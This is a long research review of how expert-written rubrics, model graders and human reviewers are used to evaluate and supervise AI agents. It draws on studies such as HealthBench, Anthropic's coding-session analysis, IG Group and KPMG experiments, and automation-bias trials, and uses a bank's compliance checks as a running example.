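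Standards can also shift between marking sessions. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate research ideas in two rounds and put the same control idea in both. If a person rated the control higher the second time, the researchers subtracted the difference from that person's other second-round ratings. A bank could do the same by including a few old assessments in each new batch. Without them, it might think the agent had improved when the officers had only become more lenient.

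A model can draft the criteria, but experts should replace or correct them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that replacing model-written criteria with experts' criteria made model graders about 27% more accurate on one benchmark. In another study, a model gave inflated scores when it graded by criteria it had written.

### How closely model graders match experts

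The best-known rubrics written by professionals are HealthBench's, which OpenAI released in 2025. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader and compared its grades with the physicians' on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Agreement between the model and physicians, measured by macro-F1, was 0.709. Agreement among physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme, so the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

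*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) rechecked the grader on a sample of 3,000 responses and got 0.707. It then used HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. Physicians had written the criteria before anyone planned to use them on Google's product, which shows that a good rubric can remain useful beyond the system it was written for.

Results in finance and law are similar. In PRBench, two experts and several models marked answers to 101 questions. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.589, and GPT-4.1's average kappa with them was 0.605. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 0.535, so a bank should test the model it plans to use.

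These averages can hide a grader whose marks don't depend on what the criterion says. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 HealthBench conversations and reversed the meaning of each criterion without changing the answer, which should have reversed the mark. The mark reversed in only 16.8% of the tests with Gemma and 32.2% of those with LLaMA, two families of open models. A small model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand, so some may have been imperfect. The failure rate is still high enough to justify the same test at a bank, where an officer could change "asks for documents" to "does not ask for documents" and see whether the mark changes.

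### What to do when experts disagree

Agreement with experts is a useful standard for a grader, but experts' disagreements with each other limit what the grader's score can prove. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 HealthBench marks from 186 physicians, usually two for each combination of answer and criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 combinations. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) reports that, on an emergency medicine benchmark, physicians gave a final diagnosis exactly the same score 52.6% of the time.

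Differences in physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on physicians' own inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate these two sources because no physician marked the same case twice.

They did find one cause that a team can do something about. For some of the questions, a separate panel of physicians had recorded whether any uncertainty came from medicine itself or from the way the question was put:

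| Uncertainty in the question | Combinations on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians could apparently agree on how an answer should handle a medical unknown. They disagreed much more when the question left out information they needed, perhaps because they made different assumptions about what was missing. But whether a question involved a medical unknown or missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even with better questions.

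A bank should therefore find out why its officers disagree before it averages their marks. Suppose two officers differ over the client with the $4 million. One may have assumed that a second sale contract exists, in which case the agent should ask about it. Or they may have read "asks for documents" differently, in which case the criterion needs rewording. Or they may agree on the facts but disagree about how much unexplained money the bank can accept. Rewording won't settle that disagreement, because the bank has no policy on the question and the head of compliance has to set one.

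Some disagreements will remain after all this. The specification should require the agent to refer such cases to a person, and the test set should record both answers. If the test set keeps only the majority's answer, the bank will count the agent as wrong whenever it agrees with a competent minority.

OpenAI put more effort into settling differences beforehand in *HealthBench Professional* (2026), its successor to HealthBench. The benchmark contains 525 tasks from clinicians' work, and three or more physicians wrote and repeatedly adjudicated each rubric over three phases. A bank that follows this method should record what its reviewers argued about, since an agent is likely to need help with the same cases.

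### LLARS, a shared workspace for experts and developers

Experts and developers often exchange prompts and outputs in separate documents and lose track of which version produced which result. *LLARS* (Steigerwald, Stieler and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source web platform that puts this work in one place. The team designed it with counsellors who advise clients by email.

On one platform, a counsellor and a developer can edit a prompt at the same time, try it on a model and restore earlier versions. The platform then runs each prompt on each model for every case, so two prompts, two models and 50 email threads produce 200 outputs. Human and model graders assess these in random order without knowing which prompt or model produced them. The platform calculates how well the graders agree and ranks the pairings of prompt and model.

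In an earlier project with the platform, five professionals and one model rated 253 email subject lines written by 11 models, to find the smallest model that could do the job. Steigerwald and colleagues also interviewed six domain experts and three developers, who said the platform saved considerable time and made it easier to work together. The experts said they could write prompts and assess outputs without guidance, and that trying prompts on a model gave them a feeling for how to phrase a task.

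The interviews show that the experts liked the platform but not that their prompts improved, because nobody compared these teams with others that used ordinary shared documents. LLARS also handles only single responses, so a bank would need something more to grade an agent that opens files, runs searches and makes several decisions before writing anything.

### Training a search system on experts' marks

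A rubric can also be used to train a model. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes several attempts at a task, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) used a rubric this way to train a small model at the investment company Vanguard. The model rewrites a user's question as a search query so that a financial services agent can find the right documents.

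Experts marked about 100 pairs of questions and rewritten queries. They gave each pair 0, 1 or 2 according to whether the documents it found answered the question, and they explained why. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, which a model then scored from 0 to 2:

| Criterion | Weight | Example score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning of the question | 0.35 | 2 | 0.350 |
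| Keeps the important names, dates and terms | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Is specific enough to find the answer | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Is a single, clean query | 0.15 | 2 | 0.150 |

Each contribution is the weight times half the score, so this query would receive 0.75 out of 1. The researchers combined the rubric score with an automatic score based on how many of the top results contained the answer and how high those results ranked.

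Graded scores help because the training method compares eight attempts at the same question, and a group whose scores are all the same contributes nothing to training. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and was scored only as a hit or miss, all eight would fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸). In the researchers' test, only 6.5% of groups had differing scores under hit-or-miss scoring. A graded search score raised that to 41.4%, and adding the rubric raised it to 44.6%.

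The rubric made a larger difference to the search results themselves, which the researchers measured on 9,000 questions that they had kept out of the training:

| Query | Answer in the top three results |
|---|---|
| The user's original question | 71.91% |
| Rewritten after training on hit or miss | 67.96% |
| Rewritten after training on the graded search score | 71.94% |
| Rewritten after training on the graded search score and the rubric | 74.00% |

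Training with the rubric produced a practical gain of about two percentage points over not rewriting the question at all. Bansal and colleagues emphasise the gain of about six points over hit-or-miss training, but that training made the results worse than leaving the question as it was. Two other models, which had no part in the training and rated the system's final answers without using the rubric, also gave slightly higher ratings when the rubric had been included in training.

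The test used Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions, and no financial documents. It therefore shows that a small amount of expert marking can improve a search system, but not that it does so at an investment company. Bansal and colleagues do not say how many experts took part. They took the examples in the grader's instructions from the same 100 pairs they used to check the grader, so the check is weaker than one on new pairs.

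Bansal and colleagues warn that the rubric applies a small group's judgment on a large scale. Any bias or blind spot in the group can spread to the trained model and affect which documents users see. If nobody on a panel has worked with clients who inherit an account, its rubric might favour queries that leave out the terms those clients need, and the search system would serve all of them badly. An officer can delete a mistaken line from a skill, but correcting an error that a model has learned usually requires retraining it.

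The researchers recommend rechecking the rubric whenever the subject, the documents or the panel changes, and having experts mark new samples periodically. At least some of those experts should come from outside the original panel, because the panel can't catch something that all its members missed.

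## Who directs agents well: workplace studies and usage records

A bank with a tested skill still has to decide who will work with the agent every day. It could choose a compliance officer who knows the subject, a developer who knows the tools, or whoever seems to get the best work out of AI. Researchers have studied this question using records from a coding agent and studies of employees at a trading company and an accounting firm. At first, the findings seem to conflict, because professional knowledge was associated with success in the coding records but did not explain who did well at the accounting firm.

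### What 400,000 coding sessions show

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent on writing and data analysis rather than programming grew from about 10% to 20% over the seven months. The study leaves out most automated runs, such as an agent working through client files overnight.

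A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. No researcher read the sessions. The model based its ratings on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. The rating applies to the task rather than the person's career, so an accountant who has never used the programming language Python counts as an expert if they specify exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong at month-end. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

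The model also judged whether users had achieved their goals. A session counted as a *verified success* only if the transcript also contained firm evidence, such as passed tests, a saved code change that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation. In about 70% of sessions, the model could infer the user's occupation from file names, documents and vocabulary. It was instructed not to treat writing code as a sign that the user was a programmer.

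| Outcome | Novices | Users with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

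"Trouble" here means errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a dissatisfied user. To adjust the rates, the researchers compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, and separated users with software jobs from the rest. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. If the same pattern held for compliance work, a competent analyst would direct an agent almost as successfully as the head of the department.

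An expert's instruction also produced more work, typically 12 actions and about 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's. In the average session, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, which an accountant can make without knowing Python, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

Working in a software occupation made much less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. This gap stayed about the same throughout the seven months. Counting partial successes, the rates were 89% and 88%. All ten of the largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software staff, though Anthropic suggests this may be because managers are more likely to tell the agent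 when they have what they asked for.

These figures cover people who had already chosen to use a coding agent. Lawyers who do so are probably more comfortable with software than most lawyers, and may attempt simpler programs than engineers would.

### One transcript, two ratings

The study's main weakness is that the same model rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. Suppose two equally experienced compliance officers each ask for a script that flags expired passports. The first officer's script works, and the officer confirms it. The second officer's script fails because the agent can't open the folder. This officer asks what the error message means and suggests a fix, and the agent explains why it won't work. The model may rate the second officer as less expert because the agent corrected them, and also mark the session as a failure. Over thousands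 of such sessions, expertise would appear to predict success even if all the officers knew the same amount.

Requiring a passed test or a saved change makes the success rating more objective, but not the expertise rating. Anthropic checked the model's labels against automatic records and found, for example, that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code had recorded code changes, but a model can pass that check without being able to recognise an expert. A stronger model also agreed with the labels in most sessions, though both models could make the same mistake. The researchers doubt that people could label such long and complex sessions reliably enough to show whether the model's labels are right. Rating expertise from the user's opening message alone would help, because the rating could not depend on how the session went.

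This problem affects the comparison between occupations less, because file names and vocabulary depend much less on whether the work succeeds. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people without programming jobs can direct agents than that professional knowledge causes success.

"Success" also has a narrow meaning here. A script that applies the wrong ownership threshold can pass every test if the agent used the same threshold in the tests it wrote, and an officer who trusts the result may well confirm it. The researchers could not see whether anyone later used the work or whether it served its purpose.

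### Working outside one's own field at IG Group

An experiment can avoid the circularity if the researchers know each person's background beforehand and someone else marks the work. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment at IG Group, a British online trading company. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) lists the 78 participants as 12 web analysts (who regularly wrote investment articles for the company's website), 26 marketing specialists, and 40 technologists such as software developers and data scientists.

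Everyone planned an article, with an outline and keywords, and then wrote it. The researchers chose at random who could use IG's own AI tools, and IG executives marked the results from 1 to 5. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives these average scores:

| Group | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
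| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

With AI, all three groups planned about equally well, and the marketing specialists wrote almost as well as the analysts, but the technologists did not. Harvard Business Review gives the technologists' average score as 3.42 without AI and slightly lower with it, while Rand gives 3.42 as their score with AI. One account may have swapped the two figures, but the technologists remained about half a point behind the other groups in both accounts. AI cut the participants' average planning time from about 63 minutes to 23, and their average writing time from 87 minutes to 22.

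Interviews suggested that the technologists fell behind because many treated the article as technical documentation and valued brevity. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) describes how they removed phrases meant to attract readers, deleted calls to action, and cut articles below the best length for search engines. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" Candelon and Bojinov say the technologists were highly capable with AI tools, so they attribute the gap to a lack of marketing knowledge.

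Harvard Business Review adds that many technologists simply pasted in the tool's suggestions, which is a different failing from editing them badly. Bojinov told the workplace publication Charter that people working in a field they don't understand perform "at the baseline of the model", catching blatant mistakes but adding little. Someone who deletes the useful parts would fall below that baseline. The experiment compared people with and without AI, so it can't show how many technologists added nothing and how many did harm. To distinguish the two, the executives would also have had to mark articles that the tool wrote alone.

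A bank could run into either problem if it had a developer supervise its client checks. The developer might mistake the phrase "according to the documents supplied" for padding and cut it from an assessment, when a compliance officer had included it to show that nobody had independently confirmed the facts. A credit risk analyst would be more like the marketing specialists and know the work well enough to recognise the phrase's purpose.

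The experiment was small, however. If random assignment split the 12 web analysts evenly, each of their averages came from about six people. It also took place in 2024, and today's models would write better first drafts. These would raise the scores of technologists who paste the drafts unchanged, but not necessarily of those who edit them badly.

Other research finds that AI helps people most in the subjects they know least. In *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), 80% of participants were highly confident in their main field but only about 27% in their second, and they found AI more useful in the second. One researcher got "not much new information" from AI about operations management, her own field, but learned from it about labour economics. In a randomised experiment reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people who studied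 a technical subject with a language model performed better afterwards, on average, than those who used traditional resources. These findings are compatible with IG's, because a beginner can learn a great deal from an answer without noticing what is missing from it.

### When corrections made the work worse at KPMG

A study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin focuses on the missing comparison with AI alone. KPMG's *AI is redefining career success. Empower your talent to thrive* reports that the participants were 523 of the firm's US staff, all with less than 18 months' service. Experienced KPMG managers designed tasks that resembled ordinary junior work, such as analysing a business's financial information, identifying risks and recommending what to do. An AI agent first did each task alone, and the researchers then compared each employee's report with the agent's.

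The researchers also measured each person's domain knowledge, critical thinking and understanding of AI, which they called foundational skills. From the record of each person's exchanges with the agent, they separately assessed how well the person planned the task, questioned the output and combined it with professional judgment. KPMG's *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI* (2026) reports three groups:

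| Result against the agent alone | Share of staff | Foundational skills | How they worked with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 50.1% (262 people) | High | Framed the problem, applied professional frameworks, refined the work over several rounds |
| About the same | 25.8% (135) | Lowest | Accepted the output with little scrutiny |
| Worse | 24.1% (126) | As high as the first group's | Criticised the output, but often on irrelevant points or in the wrong direction |

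Almost a quarter of the staff therefore produced a worse report than the agent would have produced alone, even though they knew as much as the people who improved it. Someone in this group might, for instance, spend three rounds having the agent reorganise a revenue table and never ask whether the largest customer is about to leave.

The quality of an agent's reports varies from one attempt to the next, so some people would land above or below the baseline by luck. Luck alone should put about as many people above it as below. Since 262 landed above and 126 below, employees probably improved the agent's work on the whole, provided the baseline reports were typical of what the agent could do.

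The explanation for the groups is less certain than the groups themselves. The researchers sorted people by their results and then looked for differences in how they had worked, which can't show that those differences caused the results. An employee who got a poor first draft by chance would have had more to criticise and been more likely to finish with a poor report. KPMG's description of the method omits who marked the reports and how far apart the groups' scores were, so "worse" could mean slightly worse or much worse. KPMG also has a commercial interest in the subject. McCombs School of Business' *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI*, the university's own account, lists a KPMG executive among the five researchers, and the firm uses the findings in its advice to clients.

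KPMG believes that employees can learn to work as the best group did, and it has started a training programme. A field experiment by Microsoft researchers (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026, *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*) is a reason to test such training before relying on it. The researchers gave 388 employees of a large retailer the same AI tool and varied the structure around its use. A protocol that required pairs of employees to use the AI together was associated with lower-quality documents. The protocol differed from KPMG's training, but it also looked like a sensible way to improve how people use AI.

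An earlier study by KPMG and the university offers little help with this question. KPMG's *Behaviors Behind High-Impact AI Use* (2026) analyses 1.4 million interactions by 2,597 of the firm's back-office staff over eight months. It classes about 5% of them, or some 130 people, as consistently "sophisticated" users, who returned to the AI often, refined its answers, made ambitious requests and chose their tools deliberately. But it measures ambition by the average length of a user's first prompt, so an employee who pasted in a long policy document would score highly. The reported results describe behaviour and don't show whether these people produced better work.

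### Why the studies disagree about knowledge

The three main studies measured both knowledge and success in different ways:

| Study | Measure of knowledge | Measure of success | What the researchers varied at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model's reading of the transcript | The same model's reading, with evidence such as passed tests | Nothing |
| IG Group | The person's job | Executives' marks | Whether the person had AI |
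| KPMG | Measures of domain knowledge, critical thinking and AI literacy | Comparison with the agent's unaided report | Nothing |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from who took part. KPMG's participants all worked for the same firm, had joined it recently and did tasks in or near their own area. None was as far outside their own field as an IG developer writing a marketing article, and none had twenty years' experience. Knowledge can't explain much of the difference in results among people who know roughly the same amount. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this, since success rose only slightly from intermediate to expert.

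The studies also define "expertise" differently. Anthropic's model rated people as more expert when they gave precise directions, asked the agent to verify the right points, and corrected it. KPMG counted abilities like these as ways of working with AI and measured knowledge separately. A KPMG employee who scored well on domain knowledge but steered the agent towards irrelevant issues might have received a low expertise rating from Anthropic's model. On this reading, both studies found that success goes with applying knowledge to the agent's work, but only KPMG's could show that some people have the knowledge without applying it.

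The KPMG results still conflict with the explanation from IG that people need domain knowledge mainly to judge what AI produces, because KPMG's knowledgeable staff often made the work worse. They may have known the right frameworks without having seen enough real reports to tell which faults mattered. The marketing specialists at IG had no practice writing articles, but they knew from their work what good marketing looks like. This would be tacit knowledge, like the knowledge pathologists used to spot a wrong comment on a laboratory report.

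*Beyond Black Boxes* reports a randomised experiment on business strategy whose results fit that explanation. An agentic system did not improve the quality of participants' strategic theories on average, but it did for experienced managers. Highly educated participants, such as those with doctorates, became more confident without producing better theories. A compliance department could therefore choose badly if it selects supervisors by their qualifications or their enthusiasm for AI.

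The bank would do better to test candidates on old client files. The agent would assess each file alone, a candidate would then assess it with the agent, and an experienced officer would mark both assessments without knowing which was which. A candidate whose assessments are regularly worse than the agent's needs training, however good their credentials. The bank would still need to test separately whether the candidate notices errors in finished work.

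### Agents built with local knowledge

In these studies, people steered the AI while it worked. An agent that runs from a skill depends more on whoever wrote the instructions, and it may repeat that person's choices on every file. In the *Agentic Interactions* experiment, people wrote instructions for agents that then bought and sold on their behalf. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly, and the differences tracked the writers' identity and characteristics. Who wrote the instructions often mattered more than the information or code the agents shared. Two compliance officers who give their agents the same model and policy may therefore get noticeably different client checks.

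No published experiment appears to have tested whether a firm gets better work from agents that contain its own staff's knowledge. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (Bojinov, 2026), a trial registered in February 2026, was designed to test this at an unnamed large company. It compares custom agents developed with local knowledge, an agent developed centrally, and Microsoft's standard Copilot assistant. The company expected about 2,000 of its roughly 7,000 employees to take part between 17 and 27 February. It planned to train them all and then randomly assign each to one of four groups, although the public summary describes only three approaches. The main outcome is work quality, and the researchers also planned to record how long people took, how much they delegated, and how good they thought the AI was. As of early December 2026, no results appear to be public.

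With four equal groups of about 500, the trial could detect much smaller differences than the one at IG. By the usual statistical standards, it could reliably detect a difference between two groups of about 0.18 standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation were 0.8 points on a five-point scale, that difference would be about 0.14 points. With six people in each group, as there may have been among IG's web analysts, the smallest reliably detectable difference would be about 1.3 points.

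If the local agents produced better work than the central one, a bank would have a good reason to take compliance officers off their usual work to help build agents. If the two did equally well, a central team could probably build agents for everyone, at least for tasks like those in the trial. If standard Copilot matched both, neither kind of custom agent would have been worth building. Because of random assignment, the results can't be explained by keener or more capable employees choosing one kind of agent.

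The trial might still not show why the agents performed differently. Local agents could perform better because their builders spent more time on them, so a fair comparison would need similar effort on both sides. To learn whether the experts themselves should write the instructions, researchers would also have to compare agents that professionals wrote with agents that engineers built from interviews with the same professionals. An eleven-day experiment is also too short to show whether a local agent stays accurate as rules change, or whether experts keep contributing what they know after the researchers leave.

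## Whether reviewing professionals catch an agent's errors

A bank will usually want a professional to check an agent's output before anyone acts on it, regardless of who works with the agent each day. Reviewers correct some mistakes, but they can also replace right answers with wrong ones, much as some KPMG employees made an agent's reports worse. Review helps only if the corrections outweigh the new errors.

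### What a review can add

Suppose a bank's agent handles 1,000 client files and gets 40 wrong. A reviewer reads every file, catches 60% of the wrong ones and misses the other 16. The reviewer also wrongly overturns 2% of the 960 correct ones, which adds about 19 errors. Reviewing all 1,000 files therefore reduces the number of wrong files only from 40 to about 35.

Now suppose the agent gets better or worse while the reviewer stays the same:

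| Agent's errors in 1,000 files | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| 40 | 16 | 19 | 35 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 24 |

At these rates, review adds more errors than it removes once the agent makes fewer than about 32 errors in 1,000 files. As the agent improves, the rate at which reviewers overturn correct files comes to matter most, because it applies to nearly every file while there are fewer errors to catch. If the agent made 10 errors, a reviewer who caught all of them but overturned correct files at the same rate would still add about 20. A reviewer who caught 60% of the errors but overturned only 0.5% of the correct files would reduce the total to about 9.

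This count gives all errors equal weight, but a bank would not. Clearing a sanctioned client is far worse than asking an honest client for an unnecessary document. If most wrong overturns only delay honest clients in this way, review can be worthwhile even when it increases the number of errors.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

The most direct evidence on catch rates comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians received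 unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These scores cover all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on the other three.

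The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how much of the drop came from the errors. Physicians who received a wrong recommendation also missed the help that a correct one would have given, and they might have scored no better on their own. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals did measure accuracy without AI, and wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

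*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied an assistant's natural mistakes instead of planted ones. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, all with difficult conditions. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

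When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The difference could be due to chance. Since doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion, some of what looks like deference to a machine happens because the same cases are hard for both.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found even more of this overlap in a crossover trial, in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or about 2%. In 93 of these, the pathologist using AI gave the model's wrong diagnosis, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Only the other 12 were changes from right to wrong. The pathologists therefore avoided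 the model's error at most 27 times out of 120, or 23%, far below the 60% in the illustration. A bank may catch more of an agent's errors with a reviewer who has information the agent lacks, such as a relationship manager who has met the client, than with one who reads the same documents.

Older imaging research showed that experience only partly protects radiologists from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

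### Auditors and other professionals who rejected good advice

Professionals also lose accuracy when they ignore an AI system that is right. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional-resources group. Physicians with the model evidently gained little from it, either because they rejected its answers or did not ask it useful questions.

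In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians test workflows designed for collaboration with AI. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or second opinion, but clinicians and AI together did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

Reviewers may reject an agent's correct work more often than they accept its errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time and followed wrong advice between 4% and 9% of the time. But people who ignore advice keep their own answer, whereas a reviewer who does nothing leaves the agent's answer in place. Reviewers would therefore probably overturn correct files less often than these figures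 suggest, and may let wrong answers through more often.

Auditors have professional reasons to distrust the information they receive. *Study* (Moone, 2026), an article from the University of Illinois's business school, describes two experiments by Peecher, Stirnkorb, Yamoah and Pietsch with highly experienced auditors in the Netherlands. The researchers suspected that auditors who feel unskilled with AI protect their self-esteem by discounting advice that relies on it. The auditors worked through an audit case that included good advice from specialists who had used AI. Beforehand, some wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest. In the second experiment, a third group wrote about their commute.

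Auditors who had written about a weakness were more likely to discount the advice severely, and those who had written about a strength relied on it more. Moone calls the results strong but gives no effect sizes. In an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), the researchers cite a survey in which 88% of auditors believed AI tools risk undermining professional judgment. They suggest this unease comes from a threat to auditors' professional identity. If good advice shows that a client's estimate is too optimistic, an auditor who discounts the advice may let the estimate stand.

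These experiments used only good advice, so they can't show whether the writing exercise improves auditors' judgment or just makes them more willing to accept advice. A firm would need to test the exercise with some bad advice mixed in before using it with reviewers.

Most evidence of auditors accepting bad advice comes from their work with human specialists. *Evidence specificity and auditors' heuristic responses to human and non-human specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) cites research in which auditors failed to test the data and assumptions behind valuation specialists' estimates, and other research in which they ignored the specialists' work. No published experiment appears to have measured how often auditors accept wrong advice from a language model.

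### Errors that leave nothing to see

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than wrong statements, which the reviewer can check against their sources. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns legal drafting, argues that the only way to find a missing authority or fact is to redo the work. Similarly, a compliance officer who reads a well-written assessment of a client's wealth has no reason to think of a loan agreement the agent left out.

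*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects figures on how many errors people find in clinical documents. In one study with planted errors, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. In another, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% of missing words in reports, which is easier because the rest of the sentence often shows that a word is missing. If the reviewer in the illustration caught only 30% of the agent's errors, the bank would end up with 47 wrong files, seven more than with no review.

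Review can work much better when errors are easy to spot. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often make a sentence read oddly, but a language model's mistakes usually read as smoothly as the rest of the text.

The right reviewer can still easily catch some fluent inventions. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 AI drafts and found one that recorded a splint and dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the invention, and the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions, but physicians writing the same notes by hand left out the same item 58% of the time. A firm should therefore compare an agent's omissions with its staff's before treating them as a new problem.

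### Remedies that researchers have tested

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The trial closely resembled the one with 44 physicians. In this trial, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases, and ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average judgment of three models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

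The signal can only be as good as the models behind it. These models may spot an error planted by a researcher more easily than one they would make themselves. A green light on a wrong answer could also make a reviewer less careful. A bank could check this by collecting real mistakes its agent has made and counting how many receive a green light.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), but some over-reliance can remain. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts first estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent,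 but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

Deciding first has other drawbacks. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* that reviewers may become attached to a mistaken first answer, which would raise the overturn rate. A reviewer who must form an independent view of a whole client file also has to repeat most of the agent's work. The bank could limit the requirement to one important judgment, such as whether the client's account of its wealth is plausible, and have the officer record a view from the source documents before opening the agent's assessment.

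Showing reviewers an agent's reasons and evidence has had mixed results. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem. In a randomised study summarised in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy even when they came with visual explanations. A link to the exact line of a shareholder register probably helps, because an officer can check it in seconds. A paragraph on why an ownership structure looks legitimate may only make a wrong conclusion more persuasive.

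The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* covers an experiment in which members of the public answered questions with AI advice. The AI was usually wrong on the questions the researchers chose. Paying people for accuracy raised it from 9% to 16%, but people without AI reached 27%. Telling reviewers that they are accountable may therefore do less than a firm expects.

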